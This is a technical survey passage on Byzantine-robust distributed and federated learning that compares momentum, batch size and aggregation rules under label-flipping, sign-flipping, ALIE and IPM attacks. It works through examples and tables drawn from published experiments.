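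Yang, Shi and Li (2025) prove in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* that the more Byzantine workers a rule can tolerate, the larger its worst-case error when all workers are honest. An operator who sets f high as a precaution therefore has another reason to keep the honest vectors close together.

### Momentum as an average over time

Workers can also reduce noise by reusing gradients they have already computed. A worker that sends momentum updates its running average in each round:

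mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)gₜ

The newest gradient has weight 1 − β, the one before it β(1 − β), the next β²(1 − β), and so on. If the model changes slowly, the true gradient is nearly the same in all these rounds and the average preserves it, while the independent noise partly cancels. The variance of the noise is multiplied by the sum of the squared weights:

(1 − β)²(1 + β² + β⁴ + …) = (1 − β)/(1 + β)

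Momentum multiplies the variance of the gradient noise by the factor η/(2 − η) given earlier, with η = 1 − β. At β = 0.9 the factor is 1/19, so momentum reduces noise as much as a batch 19 times as large would, without computing extra gradients. In the one-parameter example with B = 100, momentum at β = 0.9 lowers the scatter from 1 to 0.23 and raises the median from 0.71 to 0.93. The result is the same to two decimals whether the sign flippers negate their momentums or their latest gradients.

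Memory also exposes attacks that are too small to detect in a single round. Suppose a Byzantine worker adds 0.5 to a parameter's gradient in every round, where the honest standard deviation is 1. At β = 0.99, averaging over rounds reduces the honest standard deviation to 0.07 but leaves the added 0.5 unchanged, which puts the Byzantine worker's average seven standard deviations from the rest. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that some memory of this kind is necessary. Any method that does not track which worker sent which vector in earlier rounds can be left with an error of order δσ² however long it trains, even on a strongly convex loss, where ordinary training would reach the minimum. A larger batch reduces this error, but eliminating it requires memory.

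An attacker can adapt to the smaller scatter. In *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026), where the server combines the workers' momentums with a geometric median, the simulated attackers know the mean and standard deviation of the honest momentums in the current round. With this knowledge, an ALIE attacker can keep its shift within the reduced noise. Momentum then limits the size of the shift without exposing it, and small shifts in the same direction can still add up over thousands of rounds. This probably explains why larger batches helped so much in Yang and colleagues' experiments, even though all their workers already used momentum.

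The two reductions multiply. Yang and colleagues prove that the expected squared error is at most 2cδσ²(1 − β)/B once the influence of the first gradient has faded.

### The cost in delay

Momentum is a running average of gradients, so it includes gradients from the model's earlier positions as well as its current one. Their average age is β/(1 − β) rounds, which is 9 at β = 0.9, 99 at 0.99 and 999 at 0.999. If the true gradient falls steadily by 0.01 per round, the momentum overstates it by 0.09 at β = 0.9 and by 0.99 at β = 0.99. The model can then keep moving in a direction that is no longer useful.

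Farhadkhani and colleagues built their 2022 convergence proof around this trade-off. Raising β brings the honest momentums closer together, which makes false vectors easier to limit, but it also lets the honest average stray further from the current gradient. The proof sets β = √(1 − 24γL), where γ is the learning rate, so a larger β requires a smaller learning rate. They tested values of β up to 0.999, although the MNIST runs lasted only 800 steps. With β = 0.999, a momentum that starts at zero reaches only 55% of the size of a constant gradient after 800 steps.

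Momentum with a long memory also preserves false gradients. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) considers workers that switch between honest and Byzantine behaviour. After a worker turns honest again, its momentum remains contaminated for about 1/(1 − β) rounds, or 100 rounds at β = 0.99. With three workers, one of them Byzantine in each round, an attacker that changes targets can keep several momentums contaminated at once, which leaves the server without an honest majority.

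More elaborate averages have the same trade-off. The 2026 method of Li and colleagues applies the running average twice and needs no large batches for its convergence guarantee. They show that the second pass cuts the remaining variance by about half when 1 − β is small. But it also doubles the average age of the gradients, and a single average with 1 − β half as large would have about the same variance and the same average age. The lower variance is therefore not an advantage over a single average, although the guarantee also covers errors from compressing the vectors.

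### Differences that averaging leaves in place

Larger batches and momentum both reduce sampling noise, but they don't remove differences between workers' data. Suppose the workers' true gradients in the one-parameter example have a standard deviation of 1 around the overall value of 1. Even with infinite batches, the gradients then vary as much as they did at B = 100 on IID data, and the median stays at 0.71.

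The theory separates the two sources in the same way. For honest momentums, Allouah and colleagues bound the average squared distance from their mean by

3 · (1 − β)/(1 + β) · (1 + 1/(n − f)) · σ² + 3G²

where G² bounds the average squared difference between workers' true gradients and their mean. The noise term shrinks as β approaches 1, but the G² term stays the same. The 2024 paper by Farhadkhani and colleagues shows why. In each round, new noise adds to the squared distance with weight (1 − β)², while differences in the data add to it with weight 1 − β. Old contributions fade by a factor of β per round, so the totals settle at 1 − β times the noise variance and at the full size of the data differences.

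Yang and colleagues ran a small test on uneven data, using the geometric median with one ALIE attacker among eight workers. Raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased accuracy from 10.2% to 32.9%, so reducing the noise still helped, but the model remained poor. They then added Allouah and colleagues' nearest neighbour mixing, which replaces each vector with the average of its closest neighbours before aggregation. Accuracy rose to 80.6% at a batch size of 32, but larger batches now reduced it, to 58.8% at 512.

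## How does uneven data across workers change the damage?

When data are uneven, one attacker can do more damage than its share of the workers suggests. Suppose ten workers hold equal amounts of data for a binary classifier. Five hold only class 1 examples and five hold only class 0 examples. One class-1 worker attacks, so δ = 0.1, and the server uses mean aggregation.

Let h₁ and h₀ be the average gradients over class-1 and class-0 examples with correct labels. Without an attack, the server receives 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₀. If the attacker flips the sign of its gradient, the server receives

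(4h₁ − h₁ + 5h₀)/10 = 0.3h₁ + 0.5h₀

The model therefore trains as if class 1 were three fifths as common as class 0. For an input whose true probability of being class 1 is q, a flexible model learns the probability 0.3q/(0.3q + 0.5(1 − q)), which is above one half only if q is above 0.625.

If the attacker flips labels instead, one of the five class-1 workers mislabels such an input, and the share of "1" labels falls from q to 0.8q. The boundary moves to q = 0.625, as it did for the spam filter whose attackers relabelled only spam.

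| True probability q | Learned under sign flipping | Learned under label flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.40 |
| 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Sign-flipping and label-flipping produce the same decision boundary. The score and margin are both zero on the boundary, and at a margin of zero the two attacks send the same gradient. So if the gradients for an input cancel at a score of zero under one attack, they also cancel there under the other. Away from the boundary, the attacks' gradients differ in length, so the learned probabilities differ too.

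On IID data, one attacker in ten would leave the ideal boundary at 0.5. Here the boundary moves to 1/(2(1 − r)), where r is the fraction of class-1 workers that attack. With two attackers among the five class-1 workers, it moves to 0.83. With three, the model never predicts class 1, although δ is only 0.3. If there were instead two attackers, one holding class 1 and the other class 0, their shifts would cancel and the boundary would return to 0.5.

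### How robust rules discard honest workers

Robust rules can make this worse. Suppose every example in the same ten-worker setup has an identical input, so the model can learn only how common each class is. Its only parameter, the score, gives class 1 a probability p. Each honest class-1 worker sends p − 1 and each class-0 worker sends p. The sign flipper sends 1 − p and the label flipper sends p. The table shows where p settles. The correct value is 0.5, or 0.44 if the server leaves out the attacker's data.

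| Rule | No attack | Sign flipping | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.40 |
| Trimmed mean, f = 1 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Median | 0.50 | falls to 0 | falls to 0 |

When honest values form two separate groups, the median falls in the larger one. Suppose five workers hold only class-0 examples and send p, the predicted probability of class 1, while five hold only class-1 examples and send p − 1. The groups are equal in size, so the median lies halfway between them. If one class-1 worker flips its labels, six workers send p and four send p − 1, so the median becomes p. Because p is positive at every score, the server keeps lowering the score and the model stops predicting class 1.

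The same thing can happen without an attacker. Suppose seven honest workers hold class 0 and three hold class 1. With the mean, p settles at the correct value of 0.3. A trimmed mean with f = 3 drops the three lowest values, which are exactly those of the class-1 workers, just as it would if three colluding attackers had sent them, and p falls to 0.

If ten workers each hold images of a different digit, each worker is the only one whose gradient would raise the score for its digit. For example, at pixels where the sevens have ink, the gradient values for the "7" parameters from the worker with the sevens are at first the lowest of the ten, so a trimmed mean with f = 1 removes them. The model can still learn something about sevens, because the other workers lower the score for "7" on their own digits.

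### Averaging under label poisoning

Peng and colleagues argue that when data is very uneven across workers and attackers can change only labels, the server should simply average what the workers send. Their 2024 conference paper analyses workers that send full gradients, and the 2025 journal version adds sampling noise and momentum. Both analyses depend on the heterogeneity ξ and its counterpart for poisoned workers, the disturbance A. The disturbance is the largest distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and the average honest gradient. Both ξ and A are maximums over all models.

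A stays bounded because a label can change the gradient only by a limited amount. In multi-class logistic regression, the gradient for each class is the input times a number between −1 and 1, whatever the label. If the inputs are non-negative, as pixel values are, no worker's gradient is longer than √K · X, where K is the number of classes and X is the length of the longest average input among the workers. Two such gradients are at most 2√K · X apart, which limits both A and ξ.

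Very uneven data also sets a lower bound on ξ. If each honest worker holds a class that no other honest worker has, ξ is at least (1 − 1/(n − f))(1 − 1/K)X. With nine honest workers and ten classes, ξ lies between 0.8X and 6.3X, while A is at most 6.3X. This assumes that honest and poisoned workers have average inputs of similar length. A therefore cannot exceed about eight times ξ, and Peng and colleagues treat the two as of the same order.

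The error of the mean is easy to derive. If ḡ is the average honest vector and g̃ the average poisoned one, then

(1 − δ)ḡ + δg̃ − ḡ = δ(g̃ − ḡ)

and the right-hand side is at most δA long. For a robust rule F, Peng and colleagues define a coefficient ρ by requiring

‖F(g₁, …, gₙ) − ḡ‖ ≤ ρ · (largest ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖ among honest workers)

This ρ is a property of the rule, unlike the ρ² in the discussion of batch size, which is a property of the data. Every rule has a ρ of at least δ/(1 − 2δ), so ρ must be above 1 when δ exceeds one third.

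Let L be the average loss of the honest workers, L* its lower limit, θ₀ the starting model and γ the learning rate. With full gradients and a small enough learning rate, the model θ that the algorithm picks after T steps satisfies

‖∇L(θ)‖² ≤ 8(L(θ₀) − L*)/(γT) + 10ρ²ξ²

For the mean, the last term is 10δ²A² instead. The first term fades with training but the last does not, which leaves an error of order ρ²ξ² for robust rules and δ²A² for the mean. With sampling noise and momentum, the journal version proves the same orders with 15 in place of 10, and the extra noise terms fade in proportion to 1/√T.

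No method can do much better without knowing who is honest. The proof of the lower bound uses two situations that look the same to the server, with a fraction 1 − δ of the workers holding label 1 and the rest holding label 2. The label-2 workers are poisoned in the first situation, while in the second they are honest and some of the label-1 workers are poisoned. The algorithm must give the same answer in both, but the honest gradients differ by δ · min(A, ξ) at every model, so at least one of them must be at least half that long. The average squared error over training is then at least δ² min(A², ξ²)/8 in one of the two situations.

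The table compares the mean with three robust rules. FABA discards the vector farthest from the average of those that remain, repeats this for f rounds, and then averages the rest. The orders assume that A and ξ are similar. The last two columns give the proven coefficients for ten workers and a model with many parameters.

| Rule | Order of lasting error | Coefficient | 1 of 10 poisoned | 3 of 10 poisoned |
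|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 3δ√(n − f)/(1 − 2δ) | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| FABA | δ²ξ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 2δ/(1 − 3δ) | 0.29 | 6.0 |
| Centred clipping | δξ² | √(24δ) | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Mean | δ²ξ² | δ (multiplies A, not ξ) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Lower bound | δ²ξ² | | | |

Peng and colleagues omit the factor √(n − f) from the order they list for the trimmed mean, so its proven bound also gets worse as workers are added. They call the mean "order-optimal" because it matches the lower bound for every δ. The match is only up to constants, which are 15 in the upper bound and 1/8 in the lower bound, a factor of 120 apart.

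These comparisons are between guarantees, and the guarantee for the mean can be very weak, though it formally holds even when nine workers in ten are poisoned. No honest gradient is longer than √K · X, so the squared gradient never exceeds KX². With A at its ceiling of 2√K · X, the conference bound allows a lasting error of 40δ²KX², which is more than KX² once δ is above 0.16, so the bound no longer restricts anything. It is informative at larger fractions only if A is well below its ceiling.

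### Experiments with one poisoned worker in ten

Peng and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on MNIST, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, each with ten workers, one of them poisoned. They divided the data among the workers at random, with a Dirichlet parameter of 1 (mildly uneven), or with one class per worker. The static attack reversed the class numbers, and the dynamic attack replaced each label with the least likely one.

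On IID data, nearly all rules came close to the accuracy of an unattacked mean, although for logistic regression the attacked mean was visibly worse than the robust rules. With mildly uneven data, FABA and LFighter, the clustering defence against label flipping, did best for logistic regression, and the mean matched them on CIFAR-10. With one class per worker, every rule lost accuracy, but the mean lost the least for all three models under both attacks. The trimmed mean failed on both neural networks there. The mean was also generally the best rule in this split when two or three workers were poisoned. The measured ξ was close to A in this split, as the theory predicts.

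In a finer test, Peng and colleagues varied both the unevenness of the data and the strength of the attack. They trained the small network on MNIST with six Dirichlet parameters from 5 down to 0.01, and the poisoned worker flipped each label with a probability from 0 to 1. The table shows test accuracy in percent for part of this grid.

| Dirichlet parameter | Labels flipped | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
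|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 94.4 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| 1 | 80% | 94.0 | 93.2 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 93.2 |
| 1 | 100% | 94.2 | 94.0 | 94.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 92.8 | 91.4 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 85.0 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.03 | 0% | 94.3 | 93.0 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| 0.03 | 80% | 91.6 | 86.8 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 78.7 |
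| 0.03 | 100% | 83.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 | 75.1 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| 0.01 | 80% | 88.3 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 78.6 | 74.6 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

Over the full grid, the mean is the best rule in 21 of 36 settings, which comprise all six without flipped labels and 15 of the 30 with an attack. Under the standard attack, which flips every label, the mean is best only at the most uneven split. At a parameter of 0.1, it is 11 points behind LFighter.

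Most of the mean's advantage already appears in the rows without flipped labels. At a parameter of 0.01, the robust rules score 3 to 14 points below the mean without an attack. Under the full attack, the mean and FABA each lose 9.5 points, centred clipping 8.9, the trimmed mean 7.5 and LFighter 5.2. The mean therefore resists the attack no better than the other rules, but it ends up ahead because it doesn't discard or shrink what honest workers send. Yang and colleagues proved that robust rules perform worse even without an attack, and uneven data enlarge that loss.

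Some robust rules did better under a stronger attack. At a parameter of 0.05, FABA's accuracy rose from 85.7% to 93.9% when the share of flipped labels went from 60% to 80%. At a parameter of 0.03, LFighter's rose from 83.1% to 94.0% when the share went from 80% to 100%. FABA always discards a worker and LFighter always discards a cluster, so they discard an honest worker if its gradient is more unusual than the attacker's. The stronger attack probably raised accuracy by making the poisoned worker's gradient the most unusual.

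In the split with one class per worker, the poisoned worker holds all the training images of one digit. Even a server that identified and ignored that worker would have no examples of the digit, so its accuracy could hardly exceed 90%. Part of the gap to the unattacked run therefore comes from missing data. A control run without the poisoned worker, like Malkani's with the skin-lesion images, would have shown how large that part is.

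The static attack is also at its weakest in this split. Only the poisoned worker holds the attacked digit, so no honest worker's data contradicts the false labels. Once the model has learned them, the poisoned worker's gradient shrinks towards zero, instead of growing as it does on IID data. The dynamic attack avoids this because it switches to another false label when the model learns the current one. The mean's success against dynamic flips is therefore stronger evidence in its favour than its success against static flips.

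### Gradient attacks and sign flipping

These theorems do not protect the mean against a worker that can send any vector. The error of averaging is δ times the attacker's distance from the honest mean, and a gradient attacker chooses that distance. The error of a robust rule is at most ρξ, which does not depend on the attacker's vector. An operator who chooses averaging because of them must be sure that every attacker runs the real training software. The guarantee would not cover a label flipper that also multiplied its gradient by 100.

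Peng and colleagues did not analyse or test unscaled sign flipping, but the upper bound for the mean extends to it in logistic regression. Negating a gradient doesn't change its length, so a sign-flipped gradient is also at most √K · X long, and A is still at most 2√K · X. Negation also leaves the variance of the noise unchanged, and the proof uses no other property of the poisoned vectors.

The comparison with robust rules may fail under sign flipping, because a sign flipper can have a larger A. In the one-parameter example above, the honest workers send p or p − 1 and their average is p − 4/9, so ξ = 5/9 at every p. The label flipper sends p, which is always 4/9 from the honest average. The sign flipper sends 1 − p, whose distance from the honest average approaches 13/9 as p approaches 0.

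| Attack | A | A/ξ | Mean's bound δA | Honest gradient where training stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 0.44 | 0.8 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Sign flipping | 1.44 | 2.6 | 0.144 | 0.069 |

For δ = 0.1, the smallest coefficient any robust rule could have is 0.125, which gives ρξ = 0.069. The mean's bound is below 0.069 under label flipping and above it under sign flipping. So the theorem covers both attacks but guarantees an advantage for the mean only under label flipping.

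Bounded vectors do not rule out divergence either. In the earlier example with four honest workers holding x = 1 and an attacker holding x = 10, sign flipping drove the parameter from 0 to minus infinity. The attacker's vector is never more than 11 from the honest average, so A is at most 11 and the bound on the squared gradient is 10 × 0.2² × 11², or about 48. The honest squared gradient never exceeds 1, so the model satisfies the guarantee even as it diverges. The honest workers in that example are identical, so ξ is zero, and any rule with a finite ρ would recover their gradient exactly.

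Sign flipping should also do more harm than static label flipping when the attacker is the only worker with examples of a class. The model soon gets those examples badly wrong, and label flipping is much weaker than sign flipping on such examples. The mean's good results with one class per worker may therefore not carry over to sign flipping.

### Networks without a server

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, extend the comparison to workers that train without a server. Each worker keeps its own copy of the model, takes a gradient step, exchanges models with its neighbours in a network and combines what it receives. A robust rule can perform poorly for some workers in this setting, because attackers may make up a large share of one worker's neighbours even if they are rare overall.

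The paper uses δ for the fraction of poisoned workers in the whole network and δ_max for the largest fraction in any honest worker's neighbourhood, counting the worker itself. In the weighted mean, the weights on each worker's incoming models add up to 1, and so do the weights on its outgoing models, so every worker has the same total influence on the network's average model. When the data are uneven enough for A and ξ to be of the same order, the lasting error is of order δ²ξ² for the weighted mean and δ_max²ξ² for the best rule in a large class of robust rules. That class contains rules that output the honest vector whenever the honest inputs are identical and in the majority.

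The experiments used ten workers, one of them poisoned, in three kinds of network.

| Network | What is unusual about it | Best rules with very uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Two-castle | δ_max = 1/9, slightly above δ = 1/10 | weighted mean among the best |
| Line | the poisoned worker separates the honest ones into two groups | weighted mean |
| Fan | honest workers form a line and δ_max = 1/3 | weighted mean |

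The ratio between the two theoretical errors is (1/3)²/(1/10)², or about 11, on the fan, but only 1.2 on the two-castle network. The upper bound for robust rules also requires the honest workers to be well connected to one another, which they are not on the line or the fan. Peng and colleagues trained a logistic regression on MNIST and a larger model, ResNet18, on CIFAR-100 (small photographs of 100 kinds of object). With IID data, the robust rules matched the weighted mean on the two-castle and line networks and beat it on the fan. With ten classes of CIFAR-100 per worker, several of the robust rules lost much of their accuracy on the line and the fan.

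On the line, the only path between the two honest groups runs through the poisoned worker. The weighted mean relies on that worker, which still follows the protocol and passes on what it has learned from each side. A robust rule may reject the poisoned worker's model and cut the network in two. But if that worker sent false models instead of using false labels, averaging would spread them to both sides.

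### Repairing the robust rules

The other approach keeps protection against arbitrary vectors and is meant to stop robust rules from discarding honest workers. Karimireddy and colleagues' bucketing divides the workers' vectors into small random groups, averages each group and gives the averages to a robust rule. Allouah and colleagues' nearest neighbour mixing replaces each vector with the average of the n − f vectors closest to it, including itself. Both methods bring the honest inputs closer together before the robust rule combines them.

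A rule from July 2026 changes the aggregation itself. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* picks the output v that minimises

Σᵢ min(‖gᵢ − v‖², τ²)/2

Vectors within a distance τ of v count as they would in an average. Vectors farther away have no influence on v because the penalty is constant beyond τ.

The table compares these methods under the two attacks in the one-parameter example. It gives the value at which p settles, with buckets of two, f = 1 for mixing, and τ set as in the paper's theory.

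| Rule | Sign flipping | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Median alone | falls to 0 | falls to 0 |
| Mixing, then median | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Mean | 0.375 | 0.40 |
| Truncated quadratic | 0.375 | 0.40 |
| Bucketing, then median | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Bucketing helps the median because most random pairings produce several buckets with one worker of each kind. Under label flipping, six workers send p and four send p − 1. In 900 of the 945 possible pairings, the median bucket is mixed, with value p − ½, and in the other 45 it is p. Over many rounds, p stays near 0.48. In the example with seven class-0 workers, three class-1 workers and no attacker, bucketing gives 0.33, close to the correct 0.3, while the plain median gives 0.

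Bucketing lowers the fraction of attackers that a rule can withstand, because one false vector contaminates a whole bucket. With buckets of two, that fraction falls from one half to one quarter in the worst case, according to the truncated-quadratic paper. For example, ten workers make five buckets, so three attackers in separate buckets control the median.

**Nearest neighbour mixing** changes a rule's robustness coefficient from κ to at most 8δ(1 + κ)/(1 − δ), so its guarantee depends strongly on δ. The guarantee improves only when δ is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is less than one ninth for every κ. For the median, the proven coefficient falls from 4.2 to 0.8 at δ = 0.02 but rises slightly, from 5.1 to 5.4, at δ = 0.1. Mixing can still help above this threshold, as it clearly does for the median in the table, where δ is 0.1.

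Mixing reduces the effect of uneven data but does not remove it. Bolatov and colleagues combine mixing with momentum and steps of fixed length. Their bound on the length of the gradient contains a term, 4κζ, that further training cannot reduce. Here κ is the coefficient in their version of the definition, and ζ² bounds the average squared difference between honest workers' gradients and their mean. The term vanishes only if all honest workers have the same gradient.

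**The truncated-quadratic rule** has no advantage over averaging in the table, because it never rejects either attacker. The paper's theory sets

τ² = (1 − δ)/δ · (D² + s²)

where D is the distance of v from the honest mean and s² is the average squared distance of honest vectors from it. In the example, s is 0.50 and τ is at least 1.49. The sign flipper is never more than 1.44 from the honest mean and the label flipper is always 0.44 from it, so both count in full. The wide radius protects honest workers with unusual data, and it protects mild attackers as well.

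The rule improves on centred clipping mainly when attackers send large vectors. Under clipping, attackers that all push the same way still shift the result. The paper proves that, for small enough δ, the squared error then settles at δ/(1 − 2δ) times s². If the sign flipper in the example multiplied its vector by 10 when p is 0.44, clipping would settle 0.18 from the honest mean, while the truncated-quadratic rule would ignore the attacker completely. In the paper's experiments on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, the rule did better than its competitors in most cases.

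The paper also reports that the rule stays robust if the server assumes that about half the workers are Byzantine, so the operator would not need to know δ. The ten-worker example gives some reason for caution. With δ set to one half in the formula, τ shrinks to 0.50 at the honest mean. The honest class-1 workers are 0.56 away, so they lose their influence. The output then moves towards the class-0 workers, and p falls to 0, as it does with the median.

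## How do the two attacks compare with stronger ones in tests of robust aggregation?

A Little Is Enough (ALIE) and inner product manipulation (IPM) usually damage robust rules more than sign flipping or label flipping does. ALIE and IPM attackers use what they know about the honest workers' gradients to send vectors that a rule is unlikely to reject. But even on a single dataset, any of the four attacks can be the most harmful, depending on the rule and on how the workers train.

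### The formulas

Let ḡⱼ be the mean of the honest workers' values for parameter j in the current round, and let sⱼ be their standard deviation. Every Byzantine worker sends the same vector, whose value for parameter j is

- ALIE: ḡⱼ − z·sⱼ
- IPM: −ε·ḡⱼ

The attackers choose the positive numbers z and ε. For IPM they need the honest mean, and for ALIE they also need the standard deviation for every parameter. Attackers without access to the honest gradients can estimate both from gradients computed on their own data, which works best when the data are IID. Estimating a standard deviation takes several gradients, so the attackers have to share information. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) studies attackers that can't communicate and therefore excludes ALIE-type shifts.

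Gilad Baruch and colleagues, who introduced ALIE in 2019, choose z so that the attackers and the honest workers whose values lie even farther out together form a majority. With four attackers among ten workers, a majority is six, so two honest values need to lie farther out. If the six honest values follow a normal distribution, a third of them lie more than 0.43 standard deviations below the mean, so z can be about 0.4. With 24 attackers among 50 workers, only two of the 26 honest values need to lie farther out, and z can rise to about 1.4. Experimenters don't always follow this rule. Farhadkhani and colleagues set z = 1 throughout, even with 5 attackers among 25 workers, where the rule gives only 0.25.

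Inner product manipulation (IPM) was introduced by Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, who also wrote *Zeno*. Under mean aggregation, it has the same average effect as sign flipping with the flipped gradients multiplied by ε. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) tests IPM at ε = 0.5 and ε = 100, with 5 attackers among 20 workers. At ε = 100, the average step points the wrong way and is about 24 times as long as it would be without attackers. At ε = 0.5, the step keeps its direction and 62.5% of its length, compared with 50% under a plain sign flip, so IPM is the milder attack on an undefended server. The small ε is meant for attacking robust aggregation rules.

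### Why a nearby vector can do more harm than an opposite one

Suppose ten workers, three of them Byzantine, train a model with 10,000 parameters, and the server uses Krum. The true gradient has length 0.2. Noise in an honest gradient has a standard deviation of 0.01 per parameter, so the noise vector has length 1. Krum scores each vector by the sum of its squared distances to its five nearest neighbours.

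The squared distance between two honest gradients is about 2 because each has its own noise. A sign-flipped gradient also has its own noise, and its squared distance from an honest one is about 2.16. Krum therefore gives honest gradients a score of about 10.0 and flipped ones about 10.5. The gap is small, but with 10,000 parameters random variation is rarely large enough to eliminate it, so Krum usually picks an honest gradient.

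An ALIE vector with z = 0.3 starts from the honest mean, in which most of the noise has cancelled. Its squared distance from each honest gradient is 0.95, less than half the squared distance between two honest gradients, and its two copies are at distance zero from it. Its score is 2.8, lower than the 6.8 of an honest vector, so Krum picks it. The server then receives the honest mean plus a shift of length 0.3, and this shift is longer than the true gradient.

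Under sign flipping, the gradient that Krum picks contains noise of length 1. The noise points in a new direction every round, so its average over 100 rounds has length 0.1. The ALIE shift is smaller in each round, at 0.3, but it has the same sign in every parameter and every round, so its average is also 0.3.

IPM with ε = 0.5 defeats Krum in the same way, with a score of 3.8 against 7.8. Krum then outputs −0.5 times the honest mean, so training moves the model in the opposite direction to the honest update.

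| Attack by 3 of 10 workers | Plain averaging gives | Krum gives |
|---|---|---|
| Sign flipping | 0.4 times the honest step | one honest gradient |
| ALIE, z = 0.3 | the honest step plus a shift of 0.09 | the honest step plus a shift of 0.3 |
| IPM, ε = 0.5 | 0.55 times the honest step | −0.5 times the honest step |
| IPM, ε = 100 | −29.3 times the honest step | one honest gradient |

Krum does better than averaging against sign flipping and large IPM vectors, but worse against ALIE and small IPM vectors. The noise in the example is spread evenly over the parameters, which isn't the case in real networks, but experiments show the same pattern.

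### Six attacks on ten workers

Allen-Zhu and colleagues ran their tests in 2020 with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Four of the ten workers were Byzantine, except in the Krum column of the table below, where three were. Their own defence, the safeguard, adds up each worker's gradients over windows of one and six passes through the data, and excludes any worker whose total is too far from the majority's. The table gives test accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, where training on the honest workers alone reached 91.7%. In the delayed attack, a Byzantine worker sends its gradient from 1,000 steps earlier.

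| Attack | Median | Geometric median | Krum | Zeno | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 31.9 | 83.1 | 83.5 | 91.7 | 92.4 |
| Delayed gradient | 29.4 | 74.4 | 79.3 | 77.3 | 91.4 |
| Sign flipping | 22.0 | 59.7 | 70.9 | 22.4 | 92.1 |
| Sign flipping × 0.7 | 21.6 | 20.0 | 24.5 | 33.4 | 92.1 |
| Sign flipping × 0.6 | 21.4 | 23.1 | 28.7 | 74.5 | 89.3 |
| ALIE, z = 0.3 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 22.4 | 33.4 | 91.8 |

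Against Krum and the geometric median, label flipping is the weakest attack and ALIE is among the strongest, roughly as expected. Against Zeno, plain sign flipping is the most damaging of the six attacks. Zeno scores a gradient by whether a step along it lowers the loss on a small sample, and ten images were too few to tell whether the step would raise or lower the overall loss.

Shrinking the flipped gradient makes it far more harmful to Krum. In the example with 10,000 parameters, multiplying a flipped gradient by 0.6 shrinks its noise, which brings it closer to the other gradients. Its score is then 5.8, lower than the 8.4 of an honest gradient, so Krum picks it. A test that uses only the plain flip, or only a flip scaled up by 4 or 10, misses this weakness.

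Under sign flipping, Krum reached 70.9% accuracy, while plain averaging reached 81.4% even with four attackers instead of three. Averaging beat all four of the older rules in the table. On CIFAR-100 it reached 38.3%, and the best of those rules reached 28.3%. Readers can mistake a harmful rule for a protective one if a paper reports the rule's accuracy under sign flipping without the figure for averaging.

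The safeguard withstands ALIE because its memory exposes a steady shift. After 100 steps, the totals of any two honest workers were between 5.3 and 6.3 apart, while an honest worker's total and an attacker's were at least 12.5 apart. The server caught all four attackers within 150 steps.

### How label flipping can help the model and still cost accuracy

The safeguard caught none of the label flippers, but its accuracy was slightly above the ideal. It scored 92.4% on CIFAR-10, and its two versions scored 68.8% and 69.4% on CIFAR-100, where the ideal was 68.0%. Allen-Zhu and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to label smoothing, which can improve a classifier. They find it alarming that other defences lost accuracy under something that is hardly an attack.

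The two results are compatible because most of those defences discarded good data. A delay of 1,000 steps equalled two passes through the 50,000 training images, so each worker processed about ten images per step. The safeguard averaged all ten workers' gradients. Zeno failed to separate the flippers from the rest, so it averaged six workers more or less at random and reached 91.7%. Krum and this version of the geometric median output a single worker's gradient, based on about ten images, and reached 83%.

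Li, Ngai and Voigt's results support this explanation for Krum. On CIFAR-10 with IID data, their Krum run reached 67.5% accuracy without an attack and 67.9% under label flipping, so label flipping wasn't the reason for its poor performance.

The evidence that label flipping helps is weaker. When the safeguard catches every sign flipper, it trains on the same six honest workers as the ideal run, yet its two versions scored 91.9% and 92.1%, compared with 91.7% for the ideal run. Differences of a few tenths of a point therefore mean little, and the gain on CIFAR-10 is only 0.7 points. Label flipping also resembles label smoothing only loosely when there are ten classes, because reversing the class numbers doesn't spread the probability taken from the correct class evenly over the others.

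In Li, Ngai and Voigt's tests, when a quarter of the workers flipped labels, the accuracy of plain averaging fell from 82.4% to 75.9% and that of the median fell from 78.8% to 59.6%. Whether label flipping instead helps training by acting as a regulariser seems to depend on the network and the training settings as much as on the attack.

### Four attacks with and without momentum

If the older rules are vulnerable to ALIE because they lack memory, momentum should help them. Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) tested this with a method called RESAM (resilient averaging of momentums). Their 1,512 settings covered all four attacks, with ε = 0.1 for IPM, and the main comparison had five Byzantine workers.

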